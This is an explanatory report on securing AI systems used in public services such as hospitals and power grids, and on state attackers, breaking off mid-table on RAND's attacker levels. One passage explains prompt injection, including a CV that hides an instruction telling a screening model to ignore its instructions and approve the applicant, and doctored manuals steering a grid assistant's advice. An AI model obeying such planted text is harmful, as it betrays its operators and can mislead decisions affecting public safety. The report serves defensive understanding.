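# Security of AI systems used in public services, and how geopolitics shapes their protection

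## What does securing an AI system that the public depends on involve?

AI security in public services means protecting the AI systems used by hospitals, utilities, banks and public offices from anyone who wants to spy on them, tamper with them or shut them down. It has to cover the whole *AI deployment*, which is a model in use together with the data, software, networks, computers and people it works with, because an attacker can start from any of these.

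These services have used AI for decades. *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, a Georgetown University workshop report by Crichton, Ji and colleagues (2024), traces the automated scanning of security logs back to the 1990s. Large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and answer requests in ordinary language, are newer, as are AI agents, which can also take actions through other software. In 2024 Crichton and colleagues found no explicit example of such generative AI in the systems that run physical equipment. Even then, this was weak evidence that there was none, because many of the government reports they read did not specify what kind of AI an operator had. By December 2026, *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment study by Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), described AI as becoming essential to managing the American energy grid and protecting communications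 networks.

### Which services, and what can go wrong

A *public-interest setting* is a service whose failure harms people who cannot easily go elsewhere, such as health care, power, water, payments or public administration. A household cannot switch to another water main the way a shopper can leave a store whose chatbot has broken. *Essential service*, a glossary entry from the European Union Agency for Railways, quotes a similar definition from a 2022 EU directive, under which a service is essential if society, the economy, people's health and safety or the natural environment could not do without it.

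*Critical infrastructure* is a more formal category, covering the systems a government has listed as essential to public safety, the economy or national security. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes the US definition, set by a 2001 statute, which covers systems and assets so vital that their loss would have "a debilitating impact" on security, the national economy, or public health or safety. The US government sorts them into 16 sectors, and private companies own much of the infrastructure in those sectors. Being listed can bring duties and government help. A small town's benefits office may never be listed, even though its clients cannot claim benefits anywhere else.

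Some of these services also run on *operational technology* (OT), the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and switches. Pendleton and colleagues contrast OT with office computing, using the example of a bank where a failed AI model might send a customer a needless fraud alert, whereas a failed control system at a utility can cut off power or water. The comparison somewhat understates the harm a bank failure can do, because a payment system that stops for two days leaves people unable to buy food. But OT failures can also cause direct physical harm, and engineers use the word "safety" for protection against it. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight other agencies, from seven countries in all, uses "safety" only for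 physical safety and "security" for protecting information and the systems that hold it.

Security in that sense has three parts. Suppose a hospital uses a language model to summarise patients' records for the doctor on duty.

- *Confidentiality* means that only people with permission can see the information. The hospital loses it if an outsider gets hold of the summaries and learns which patients have HIV.
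- *Integrity* means that nobody improperly changes or destroys information or technology. The hospital loses it if someone deletes a penicillin allergy from a record and the model then writes a fluent summary without it.
- *Availability* means that the system works when people need it. The hospital loses it if the link to the model drops at three in the morning and the doctor has to read the whole file.

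The integrity failure is probably the hardest of these to notice at the bedside, because the wrong summary looks exactly like a correct one, while a blank screen is obvious.

No hospital can guard against everything, so defenders write a *threat model*, which states what they are protecting, from whom, what those people can do, and what the defenders assume is safe. *Threat modeling*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, defines the practice more loosely as a form of risk assessment that models aspects of both attack and defence. The assumptions deserve the most attention. If a hospital's threat model assumes that the software supplier's updates are safe, nobody there will check them.

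### A grid assistant and its layers

*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, describes a hypothetical deployment that shows how the parts fit together. In it, a transmission operator, the company that runs a region's high-voltage lines, has an AI assistant from an outside supplier. Control-room staff use this "grid assistant" to diagnose faults, plan maintenance and decide what to do next.

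The assistant reads engineering manuals, incident tickets, notes on how the grid fits together, suppliers' advisories and the company's own procedures. It cannot operate switches itself, but it can change what the people in the control room believe. An operator who accepts its advice may switch a line in or out, alter a protection setting (the limit at which equipment disconnects itself to avoid damage) or revise the assumptions about which power stations should run. Other software may also reuse its output. Someone who tampers with one of the manuals might therefore influence a switching decision without reaching the controls. Neighbouring networks and everyone who draws power from the lines, including the hospital, depend on the control room, which depends directly on the assistant.

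Grid operators are already trying something similar. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, describe a 2025 pilot at the California Independent System Operator, which runs most of the state's grid. The tool, OATI Genie, was meant to check requests to take equipment out of service for maintenance, flag unusual ones and recommend next steps, with human operators making the final decision. EPRI (2026), a research institute for the power industry, has presented transmission operators with an application for managing alarms. The California pilot handled maintenance requests, whereas the CSIRO scenario involves live faults, but the two systems are built in much the same way.

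The central part of such a deployment is the model, which consists of *model weights*, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model.

The model learns from training data beforehand and receives retrieved data when someone asks a question. For retrieval, software searches a store of documents and pastes the relevant passages into the model's input. The California tool used both kinds of data. According to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*, the supplier trained its models on the grid operator's historical outages, internal dictionaries and operating procedures. The design described by Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan also looks up past requests and procedures when it answers. If a retrieved manual contains a false sentence, correcting the manual and refreshing the store fixes the problem, but whatever the model absorbed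 in training stays in its weights until someone retrains or replaces it. CISA warns that training can also weaken secrecy, because short-lived readings, such as voltages or flow rates, may remain accessible for longer once a model has trained on them.

Connected tools are the programs a model can call on, such as a document search, a ticketing system or, in a bolder design, the controls themselves. They determine what the deployment can do. The California tool had four agents. In July 2025 staff were testing them one at a time because, a project member told Latitude Media, AI systems can hallucinate, or produce plausible falsehoods.

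The network's layout determines which systems can reach each other. Industrial engineers often describe it with the Purdue model, which runs from level 0, the sensors and motors, up through local controllers and site-wide supervision to levels 4 and 5, the office systems. CISA generally places current small predictive models at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the control network. The grid assistant would therefore normally sit in the office layers, outside the OT. CISA prefers designs in which the control network pushes data outward and the AI system has no persistent access back into it. Some OT devices weaken this separation because they now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work.

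The computers sit in a data centre, which needs electricity, cooling, staff and locks. According to OATI's *Under the Hood of CAISO's AI Outage Management Pilot*, a page from the Californian tool's supplier, the tool runs in OATI's private data centres. The grid operator therefore relies on buildings it does not run.

The last layer is the supplier and its own suppliers. The *AI supply chain* is everything an AI deployment depends on, including data, models, software, chips, cloud providers and updates. Thapa and colleagues point out that a fault or break-in high up this chain can affect organisations that look independent of each other. In such a *shared failure*, two utilities with separate staff and networks can go wrong at the same time because both use the same model. Suppliers also answer to governments, and CISA reminds operators that a foreign company may have to obey directions from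 its home state that go against its customers' interests.

### How this differs from securing ordinary software

Much of the work is the same as for other computer systems. CISA says access controls, encryption and audit logs still apply, and a hospital that neglects them can't make up for it by securing the model. But control rooms developed around the assumptions that equipment behaves within known bounds, networks stay separate, engineers know what their components contain, and decisions happen at human speed. Thapa and colleagues argue that advanced AI makes all four harder to rely on.

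Keeping behaviour within bounds is harder for a language model than for a protection relay. A relay set to trip at a certain current should do so every time, whereas a language model may answer the same question differently each time because its engineers usually build in some randomness. An operator can often reduce the randomness, which helps when reconstructing an incident, but a larger difficulty remains. A small change in wording can produce a different answer, and nobody can test every wording. A successful test of the grid assistant therefore covers only a sample of its behaviour and can't guarantee the rest. CISA concludes that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

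The components of an AI system are also harder to identify. Suppliers of ordinary software can at least list its parts in a document known as a software bill of materials. CISA tells operators to ask for one that covers AI, but Thapa and colleagues judge the tools for producing it immature, so an operator may not be able to find out everything its assistant depends on. Even a complete list would not explain why the system gave a particular answer. When the grid assistant recommends the wrong switch, engineers may find no faulty line of code to fix, and CISA lists longer recovery times as one result. Methods for explaining a model's decisions exist, but the agencies consider it an open question whether they are good enough for OT.

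Language models differ most sharply from ordinary software in that they do not separate instructions from other text. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains the problem in a December 2025 article, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*. For decades attackers have typed database commands into web forms in the hope that the database would run them. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the user's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. A language model receives a single stream of text and predicts what comes next, and nothing in its workings marks one sentence as an instruction and another as material to process. His example is a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application, and the model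 may obey. He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully prevent this kind of attack, which is called *prompt injection*.

Developers can train a model to give less weight to instructions inside documents, and can label which text is instructions and which is data. Both measures make attacks less likely to succeed, but neither separates instructions from data as firmly as a database does. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan present document retrieval as a way to reduce hallucinations, since answers then rest on sources that staff can check. But retrieval also adds text from manuals and suppliers' advisories to the grid assistant's input, which gives outsiders a way to send it instructions.

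### AI depends on infrastructure, and infrastructure on AI

Data centres need power and water, and their customers need telecommunications to reach them. Pendleton and colleagues stress that the companies supplying these services now depend on data centres too, because they increasingly use AI to run their operations.

The grid assistant depends directly on the grid it helps to diagnose. Suppose a storm damages several lines and the fault spreads towards the data centre or its telecoms links. Backup generators may power the data centre for a while, but if they or the links fail, the control room loses the assistant during the kind of event it bought the assistant for. Staff can use manual methods if they still know them, though CISA warns that heavy reliance on AI may erode those skills. The agencies therefore want every AI-enabled process to have a way to revert to conventional automation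 or manual control.

It is hard to say how likely a failure is to travel round such a loop. Thapa and colleagues included 226 sources in their review but could use only 23 of them on how AI failures spread between systems, compared with 157 on the new abilities that AI gives attackers and defenders. They call the evidence on spread comparatively sparse. The mutual dependence is clear, but estimates of its size so far rest mostly on engineering judgement.

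### Protecting the state and protecting the people

For these systems, *national security* means protecting the state and its ability to govern, defend itself and keep the economy running. *User protection* means protecting the data and rights of the people who use or depend on a system, and their access to the service.

The idea of critical infrastructure began with the interests of states. The Congressional Research Service traces it to the years between the world wars, when British and American theorists asked which parts of an enemy's industry to bomb. In the late 1990s, American policymakers asked much the same question about their own country's systems. The American definition includes public health and safety, but only at a national scale. If thieves publish the records of one clinic's 4,000 patients, they seriously harm every patient, but the breach doesn't have the debilitating effect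 on the country that the definition requires.

Other definitions focus more on the individual. The European Union's Cybersecurity Act (2025) defines cybersecurity as the protection of systems, their users and "other persons affected by cyber threats", while leaving national security to the member states. Ronald Deibert, who founded the Citizen Lab, a research group on digital threats to human rights, goes further. Citizen Lab's *Ronald Deibert on Moving Towards a Human-Centric Approach to Cybersecurity* (2018) sets out his argument that security policy puts the state first when it should put the individual first, with human rights law as the standard and independent bodies overseeing the agencies involved. Readers who reject his view of what governments should value can still find the distinction between protecting the state and protecting the individual useful.

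The two aims usually require the same work. Keeping intruders out of the grid assistant protects both the state's power supply and the patient on a ventilator at home. But the aims can conflict over methods. For example, a government might want the hospital's AI supplier to store every question that doctors type, so that investigators can look for foreign spies among the users. This could help catch a spy, but it would also create a second copy of patients' confidential information somewhere the patients did not choose.

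## Why do foreign governments have an interest in these systems?

A foreign government might also want to read the stored questions in that example. A state may attack the computers behind a public service for four reasons: to spy, to stop the service or threaten to, to influence the decisions of people who rely on it, or to keep access for a later crisis. One intrusion can serve several of these aims. In the documented cases below, the attackers mostly targeted a network or a building, and AI was either absent or one of many things running there.

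### Espionage

An intelligence service can learn from hospital records which officials are seriously ill or in treatment for addiction, and so whom it might put under pressure. AI systems give it two more sources, *prompts* (the requests people type into a model) and *logs* (the system's record of those requests and the answers). Both can reveal more than the files the assistant draws on, because people explain to an assistant what they are trying to do. For example, an engineer who asks a power grid's assistant why a certain relay keeps tripping has recorded a weakness that may not appear in any manual. An intruder with one stolen login could also use the assistant to search a whole store of documents.

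The known cases concern ordinary networks. In July 2026 the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, accused the 16th Centre of the FSB, Russia's Federal Security Service, of spying on French government bodies since 2010 and on France's defence industry in 2025. According to the UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions*, Russia has also spied on targets around the world using logins obtained through Lumma Stealer, a criminal program that collects sensitive information from infected devices. CERT-EU's *Cyber Brief (November 2025)* (2025) reports a China-linked campaign in which the attackers used AI as a tool against thirty organisations.

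None of these accounts mentions a state taking prompts or logs from a public service's AI system. That is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because victims of successful spying often don't notice it.

### Disruption: the strikes on Amazon's data centres

A foreign state that stops a public service hurts the people who use it, and can offer to let it resume if their government makes concessions. Large data centres make this easier because many organisations depend on a few of them.

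On 1 March 2026, Iranian Shahed drones struck two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing to other organisations. Debris from a nearby strike damaged a third AWS site, in Bahrain, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. Iran was retaliating for an American and Israeli assault that had killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

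Amazon at first blamed the outages on connectivity and power problems. It later said the strikes had caused structural damage, cut power and led to water damage from the fire-suppression systems, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*. Fire crews also shut off power and generators while they put out the fires. The strikes disrupted about 60 AWS services. AWS splits each region into "availability zones", physically separate data centres with their own power, network and cooling, so that customers can keep running if one fails. The drones hit two of the UAE's three zones, so a bank that had planned for losing one could still have lost service.

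*Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports outages across the region in services including banking, payments, delivery apps and business software. Amazon advised customers to back up their data and move their applications to other regions, which complicates the argument for keeping data within a country's borders.

Iran's Fars News Agency said on Telegram that the Bahrain site was deliberately targeted to identify what such centres do for the enemy's military and intelligence work. That claim is a little odd, since Bahrain was the only site the drones did not hit directly. Another agency, Tasnim, published the Revolutionary Guard's list of "legitimate targets", which included the offices and infrastructure of AWS, Google, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Nvidia.

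The US military runs some of its work on AWS. Kahn reports that this includes using Claude, a language model from the American company Anthropic, for some intelligence tasks. It is not known whether the strikes affected any military work, and AWS declined to comment on Iran's claim. AI may have been part of Iran's reason for attacking the buildings, but the Iranian statements refer to military and intelligence support in general.

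RUSI considers it highly likely that Iran hit the UAE sites on purpose, because it had struck other Gulf targets fairly precisely and a data centre is a large thing to aim at. The commentary offers three possible rationales, which could all be true at once:

- *Imposing costs.* Gulf states have invested heavily to attract American technology companies and reduce their dependence on oil and gas. Drone strikes damage their reputation as a safe place to build, and harm to those companies can also reach the US stock market.
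- *Hitting or probing military capabilities.* A strike might interrupt enemy work, or reveal by its effects whether any was there. RUSI thinks Iran very probably didn't know what the buildings held, so it could not have counted on this.
- *Disruption for its psychological effect.* When payments and banking fail, people far from the fighting feel the war.

Imposing costs and unsettling the public both work whatever the servers were running, so they seem the more convincing explanations.

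### Why mixed use makes the law hard to apply

Under the laws of war, the rule of *distinction* requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilian ones and spare the civilian ones. The rule of *proportionality* requires, in RUSI's summary, that the military benefit of a strike be greater than the harm to civilians. A data centre that an army owns or runs is a lawful target, but the law protects one that a cloud company runs for civilian customers. A data centre that serves both military and civilian users can be a lawful target if the attack meets certain conditions.

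An observer can see whether tanks cross a bridge, but nobody outside a data centre can see whose software its servers are running. RUSI notes that the big cloud companies do not disclose who their clients are or where each client's work runs, and that work can move almost seamlessly between buildings and regions. An attacker might learn on Monday that an army's planning tool runs in a certain building and bomb the building on Tuesday, after the tool has moved and only a hospital's records remain.

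This mobility also makes proportionality harder to judge. If an army can quickly shift its work elsewhere, destroying one data center gains the attacker little, while a clinic that never paid for a second cloud region loses its service. The harm to civilians includes outages, lost data and failures in other infrastructure. An attacker can hardly estimate this harm in advance when most governments, according to RUSI, don't know in detail which data centers their own critical services depend on.

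RUSI reports that some people consider the Iranian strikes unlawful. In its own view, even if the sites had hosted American or Israeli military work, this would not necessarily have justified the harm to civilians. Without excusing Iran, it adds that American and Israeli attacks have also hit Iranian civilian infrastructure. A hospital's cloud provider can make its data centre a military target by taking on an army as a customer, and the hospital may never find out.

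### Disruption: the attack on Polish energy sites

On 29 December 2025, during a spell of cold and snowstorms, hackers tried to destroy equipment and data at several sites in Poland. The targets were a manufacturing company, at least 30 wind and solar farms, and a large plant that produces electricity and heats the homes of nearly half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national team that responds to computer attacks, compares the attacks to arson.

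Each farm had an internet-facing device that let staff log in remotely with only a password. The attackers got through this device to the substation that connects the farm to the grid, where many controllers still had their factory passwords. They deleted the files on one type of controller and loaded corrupted software onto another common type, which made it restart in an endless loop. Grid companies lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity.

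Between March and July 2025, someone explored the large plant's network, paid particular attention to machines with "scada" in their names (a standard term for industrial supervision systems) and copied the central database of user accounts. In December, attackers launched a *wiper*, a program that destroys files, but the plant's security software blocked it. CERT Polska could not fully confirm that the same group was behind both intrusions.

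CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) disclosed another target, a smaller plant that heats the homes of 50,000 people. The attackers shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system, but operators responded quickly and nobody lost heat. The attackers got in through a private mobile-data network that let any device on it reach any other, a setup common in Poland and, CERT Polska believes, elsewhere.

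The attackers targeted controllers, office computers and industrial networks, and the reports describe no attack on an AI system. However, a language model probably wrote part of the wiper used against the manufacturer. That code was apparently meant to save time by overwriting only part of each file, but it ran slower than overwriting the whole file would have.

Accounts differ on how close Poland came to a blackout. The UK government says 500,000 people could have lost electricity, and The Record quotes a senior minister who called a blackout "very close". CERT Polska found that even losing all 30 farms at once would not have destabilised the grid. Its figure of nearly half a million counts heat customers. The UK government doesn't explain its number. It may have assumed that the large plant stopped too, or it may have confused heat with electricity. CERT Polska's account deserves more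 weight because it investigated the sites, although its calculation covers only the farms.

Attribution also took time to settle. CERT Polska found that the attackers' servers and hacked routers overlapped with those of a group called Static Tundra, which The Hacker News (2026) links to the FSB's 16th Centre. Two security companies, ESET and Dragos, had attributed the attack with moderate confidence to a different group. In July 2026, the UK and the EU formally blamed the 16th Centre.

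### Influence over decisions

A foreign government may prefer to make a service give bad advice rather than shut it down. If an attacker doctored the grid assistant's manuals, for example, the control-room staff would think the resulting mistake was their own. In a benefits office, a tampered model might mark honest claims as suspect, and the people turned away would blame their own government.

The operations documented so far try to influence people directly. The Polish government's *Statement on Russian malicious activities in cyberspace* (2026) describes Russian influence operations meant to destabilise institutions and decision-making in EU and NATO countries. The UK has sanctioned ten people behind Rybar, a media company backed by the Russian state. It accuses Rybar of spreading false stories about Ukraine and interfering in European elections, including in Moldova and Armenia.

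Neither government describes anyone tampering with an AI model's advice. Prompt injection makes this technically possible, and a public service's staff might not notice it, but these cases don't show that a state has done it.

### Access kept for a later crisis

Some intruders enter a network without damaging anything so that they already have access when a crisis begins. Getting into a well-run network can take months, and a war may not allow that much time. Security agencies call this early entry *pre-positioning*.

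The best-known case is Volt Typhoon, a group that US agencies say China sponsors. The agencies assessed that it was seeking access to the IT networks of American critical infrastructure, from which it could disrupt or destroy services in a major crisis or conflict with the United States (CISA, 2024). The group "lives off the land", meaning that it uses tools already installed on a computer, so it needs less malicious software and its commands look like an administrator's routine work. This is partly why such intrusions can last a long time. TechTarget's *CISA*, an article on a joint government advisory, reports that Volt Typhoon had access to some American targets for five years.

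The agencies have inferred the purpose of that access. A spy and a future saboteur can look the same for years, since both explore the network and collect passwords. The Polish attack makes the agencies' judgement more plausible, because someone spent months studying the large plant's industrial systems before the wiper attack. Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), also said in a 2026 lecture that adversaries are establishing footholds now, according to ITPro's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of UK critical infrastructure attacks*.

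CISA's assessment of Volt Typhoon concerns IT networks, not AI. But utilities usually keep language models on their office networks, so an intruder there may need little extra effort to reach the models and the documents they read.

### Britain's forecast for 2028

In November 2026 the NCSC said it was "highly likely" that by 2028 someone will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Ransomware locks an organisation's files until it pays. The agency also expects China and Russia to use AI routinely in their cyber operations by then. It regards China as the state best placed to use AI against critical infrastructure (Constantin, 2026, *NCSC annual review*). The headline of ABC News' *UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure by 2028, official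 says* (2026) overstates the forecast's certainty.

Horne says AI lets people find and exploit long-neglected weaknesses on a much larger scale, but has not created new ways to attack. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC likewise expects AI to make hostile actors faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals.

Officials cite the rising number of flaws that suppliers are finding as evidence. The Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, received fixes for more than a thousand flaws in a single month. This only partly supports the forecast, because each fix also protects the users who install it. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks. The NCSC itself believes defenders will keep the structural advantage, provided they invest.

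### Are states the main danger?

British figures on cyberattacks suggest that foreign governments may be interested in these systems. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its supporting organisations in the year to May 2026. The NCSC believes about 75% of them had links to states. Daily Maverick (2026) reported that Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said in April that crime such as ransomware was still the most common risk for organisations, but that most of the gravest incidents came directly or indirectly from states.

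These figures cover only the cases the NCSC handled. The NCSC is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ and may be more likely to step in when it suspects a state is responsible. Its numbers are also hard to reconcile. In April, Horne said there were about four nationally significant incidents a week, or roughly 200 a year. Constantin reports 80 for the year to August 2026, out of 1,831 reports and 337 cases that needed the NCSC's support. A change in how the NCSC grades incidents might explain the gap, though neither article mentions one.

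Most downtime appears to have causes other than security incidents. CRN's *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)* (2026) cites a Splunk report that attributes 43% of downtime events to network and IT problems, about 30% to security incidents, and 24% to application or infrastructure failures. States can be behind only part of that 30%, since it includes crime. The figures come from a company that sells monitoring software and aren't broken down for hospitals or utilities, where the mix could be different.

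The United States had a run of failures in November 2026. Chiacu, Alper and Stone (2026), in *As criticism mounts, Trump administration says tech outages not coordinated*, report disruptions on every weekday from Thursday 12 to Tuesday 17 November, including a Microsoft outage that hit email. ABC News' *What to know about recent tech outages spurring cyberattack fears* (2026) gives the explanations that officials and companies offered for most of the others:

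| Date | What failed | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| 13 November | All US flights, for several hours | Work to replace copper wire with fibre-optic cable flooded a network with data and overwhelmed an older system |
| 16 November | Online transactions at JPMorgan Chase, with delays at several other large banks | A software bug |
| 16 November | Some United Airlines departures | A "technology issue" unrelated to cybersecurity |
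| 17 November | Apple Pay, the App Store and iCloud, for a few thousand users | An internal update |
| 17 November | Signing in to Marriott's website and app | A technical issue, with no sign of an attack |
| 17 November | A classified network at the National Security Agency, which slowed down | Scheduled maintenance |

The grounding alone led to about 12,462 cancelled flights, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Outages Test System Resilience as Officials Reject Coordinated Attack* (2026). On 18 November Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, told Congress that, based on what officials knew that day, the outages were not a coordinated or state-sponsored attack. The administration was under criticism for its response, so it had a reason to deny an attack. Still, several organisations separately blamed their own bugs, updates and maintenance, which makes a single hidden attacker unlikely.

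Similarly, the phone company Verizon blamed an internal software issue for an outage in January 2026 and found no evidence of an attack, according to DigiCert (2026). The outage drew 2.3 million reports on Downdetector, a site where people report faults, although WYSU (2026), a radio station, cautions that this does not mean 2.3 million customers were affected.

The cable upgrade interrupted far more service than the attack on Poland, which caused no reported loss of heat or power to households. But that outcome depended on security software catching the wiper and operators reacting quickly. A saboteur can also choose a freezing day and attack the backups, whereas an engineer who breaks something by accident starts repairing it. Accidents and faults probably interrupt services more often than states do, and criminal attacks are more common than state ones. States seem to play the largest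 part in the most serious attacks, at least in Britain.

Crime and state activity also overlap. The UK government says that Russian intelligence services have tasked criminals with collecting intelligence, and passwords that Lumma Stealer stole from ordinary victims were used in Russian espionage. Lumma Stealer had at least 2,100 victims in Britain in the six months before the July sanctions.

Both kinds of attacker can exploit the same weaknesses. In October 2026 hackers raised the temperature in French supermarkets' refrigerators, which used outdated, internet-connected equipment with default passwords. Horne said that this was not an AI attack. Default passwords had also let the attackers into the Polish substations. Where a substation's computer had a different administrator password, they tried to guess it, failed and left the machine undamaged.

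## How does planning for a state attacker differ from planning for a criminal?

*State attackers*, meaning government agencies and groups working for them, can exploit the same weaknesses as criminals. But many defences depend on assumptions about the attacker, for example that the attacker wants money or will give up after a few weeks, and several of these assumptions may be false for a state attacker.

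Much of the public thinking on this builds on *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024). RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, security companies and AI companies about how someone might steal an advanced model.

### What changes when the attacker is a state

The first difference is money. Few organisations can make a break-in impossible, so they try to make it cost more than it would earn. RAND gives the example of a flaw in the Chrome browser that might cost $500,000 to buy or develop. A criminal gang has to earn that back from its victims, but an intelligence agency can keep a stock of such flaws and reuse them. Attacking one more hospital then costs the agency very little, although each use risks revealing the flaw. Many of these flaws are *zero-days*, which the software's supplier doesn't know about yet, so installing updates promptly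 doesn't fix them.

States can also wait longer than criminals, who lose money if they spend a year inside a network without getting paid. Most intrusions by advanced groups last for years before anyone discovers them, according to RAND, and Volt Typhoon kept some of its access to American networks for five years. Alarms that look for sudden bursts of activity may miss an intruder who copies a few files a week. A hospital that deletes its logs after twelve months can't work out how someone got in three years ago.

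Criminals are easier to deal with because they need to make a profit. A ransomware gang has to announce itself to get paid, and good backups reduce its chance of payment. A state that wants patients' records has no reason to reveal itself, and backups don't prevent copying. If a state wants to shut down a hospital, it may not offer to restore the files at any price. Backups are still worth having because staff can rebuild from them, but they don't discourage this kind of attacker.

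Criminals and states both bribe employees, and RAND puts disgruntled staff in the same class as crime syndicates. But a state can also blackmail people or get its own candidate hired. Passwords and access lists do little against someone with a genuine login, so defenders have to limit what any one person can reach and require two people for the most sensitive actions. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) report that experts at their workshop consistently ranked human spying as the top threat. The experts were discussing AI companies' research methods, which an employee can give away in a conversation. The ranking may not apply to a hospital's patient database, which takes more than a conversation to copy.

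Some governments can legally compel a supplier to hand over data, or can intercept traffic on networks they control. The supplier's promise of confidentiality then offers little protection, and encryption offers little if the supplier holds the keys.

An attacker doesn't have to be a state to tamper with software before the victim installs it. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated such attacks feasible even for amateurs, because so much AI software uses open-source components. Tampering with hardware is much harder for an amateur or a lone professional, since it takes physical access, contacts in manufacturing or a long-running presence. Defenders usually check updates with digital signatures, which show that an update came from the supplier but not that the supplier's own systems were uncompromised at the time. Security software is also poorly placed to inspect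 the chips it runs on.

A state may also want to hit many targets at once. A gang that locks the files of twenty hospitals has to negotiate with each of them, whereas a government planning for war may want all twenty to fail on the same morning. RAND estimates that the most capable countries can run more than a hundred well-resourced operations a year. Simultaneous attacks weaken emergency plans that rely on a neighbouring hospital taking patients or an outside repair firm having staff available.

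Criminals remain a serious concern. In 2024 Google's incident-response business, Mandiant, handled almost four times as many intrusions by criminals seeking money as by state-backed groups, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Cybercrime* (2025). RUSI's *Why Biasing Advanced Persistent Threats over Cybercrime is a Security Risk* argues that some successful criminals are as persistent and sophisticated as any attacker. The NCSC's Richard Horne told a RUSI audience that far too many significant incidents are still possible because organisations have neglected the fundamentals. A hospital should therefore defend against ordinary crime first, then consider what a state could do that its defences don't cover.

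### Twenty hospitals and one supplier

Attacks on many targets deserve a closer look, because they can reverse the usual advice about where to buy an AI system. Suppose that twenty hospitals each run their own system, and that each system has a 5% chance of compromise in any year. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) On average, one hospital fails each year. If the failures are independent, the chance that exactly *k* hospitals fail in a year is

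C(20, *k*) × 0.05^*k* × 0.95^(20 − *k*),

where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* hospitals out of twenty. Adding this up for every *k* from 10 to 20 gives about 1.1 in 100 million. Ten or more hospitals would fail in the same year about once in 90 million years.

Now suppose that all twenty hospitals switch to one supplier, which can afford better security and has only a 1% yearly chance of compromise. The average falls to 0.2 hospital failures a year, and each hospital fails once in a hundred years instead of once in twenty. Each patient is safer, but the country is more exposed because a single compromise now makes all twenty hospitals fail at once.

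The figure of 90 million years depends almost entirely on hospitals failing independently, which real hospitals don't do because they run the same operating systems and buy from the same few companies. RAND cites the WannaCry ransomware, which infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries and reportedly hit 40% of health care organisations. If the twenty separate hospitals also share one piece of software with a 0.5% yearly chance of a flaw that takes them all down, they will all fail together about once every 200 years.

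A state attacker changes the result even more. Suppose the whole 5% risk comes from one government, which attacks all twenty hospitals in one year out of ten and has a 50% chance of breaking into each. Each hospital still faces a 5% yearly risk, and the twenty hospitals together still average one failure a year.

| Arrangement | Yearly risk for each hospital | Average failures a year | Ten or more fail in the same year |
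|---|---|---|---|
| Separate systems, independent failures | 5% | 1 | Once in 90 million years |
| Separate systems with one common flaw | 5.5% | 1.1 | Once in 200 years |
| Separate systems, one state attacking all | 5% | 1 | Once in 17 years |
| One shared supplier | 1% | 0.2 | Once in 100 years, and all twenty fail |

The shared supplier looks better against that government, for the country as well as for the patient. But this assumes the supplier's risk stays at 1% when the same government attacks it, and it is a very attractive target because compromising it brings down twenty hospitals. If its risk rises to 5%, patients are no safer than with separate systems, and all twenty hospitals fail together once in 20 years.

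The example also assumes that the hospitals have no other way to fail. If each keeps a 3% risk of its own, perhaps from stolen staff logins, the average with a shared supplier rises to about 0.8 failures a year, which is still below one. Another assumption is that an intruder at the supplier reaches every customer. If the supplier separates its customers so that one intrusion reaches only five hospitals, a single break-in can't cause the national failure.

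Counting failures also understates the harm of a mass failure. If one of twenty hospitals goes down, the other nineteen can take its patients, but if all twenty go down at once, patients have nowhere nearby to go. A health ministry might therefore prefer separate systems even if they fail more often, while a patient choosing a hospital would reasonably prefer one that uses the shared system.

### RAND's scale of attackers

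Planners need a way to describe an attacker's strength. RAND's 2024 report sorted attacks into five levels of "operational capacity" (OC), which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce unchanged.

| Level | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget | Head start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | 1, with limited expertise | Days | Up to $1,000 | None |
| OC2 | Lone professional | 1, broadly capable | Weeks | Up to $10,000 | Own attack infrastructure |
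| OC3 | Crime syndicate, or an insider | 10 experienced professionals | Months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; insiders have less money but more access |
| OC4 | Leading state groups, in standard operations | 100 | A year | Up to $10 million | Legal cover, interception of communications |
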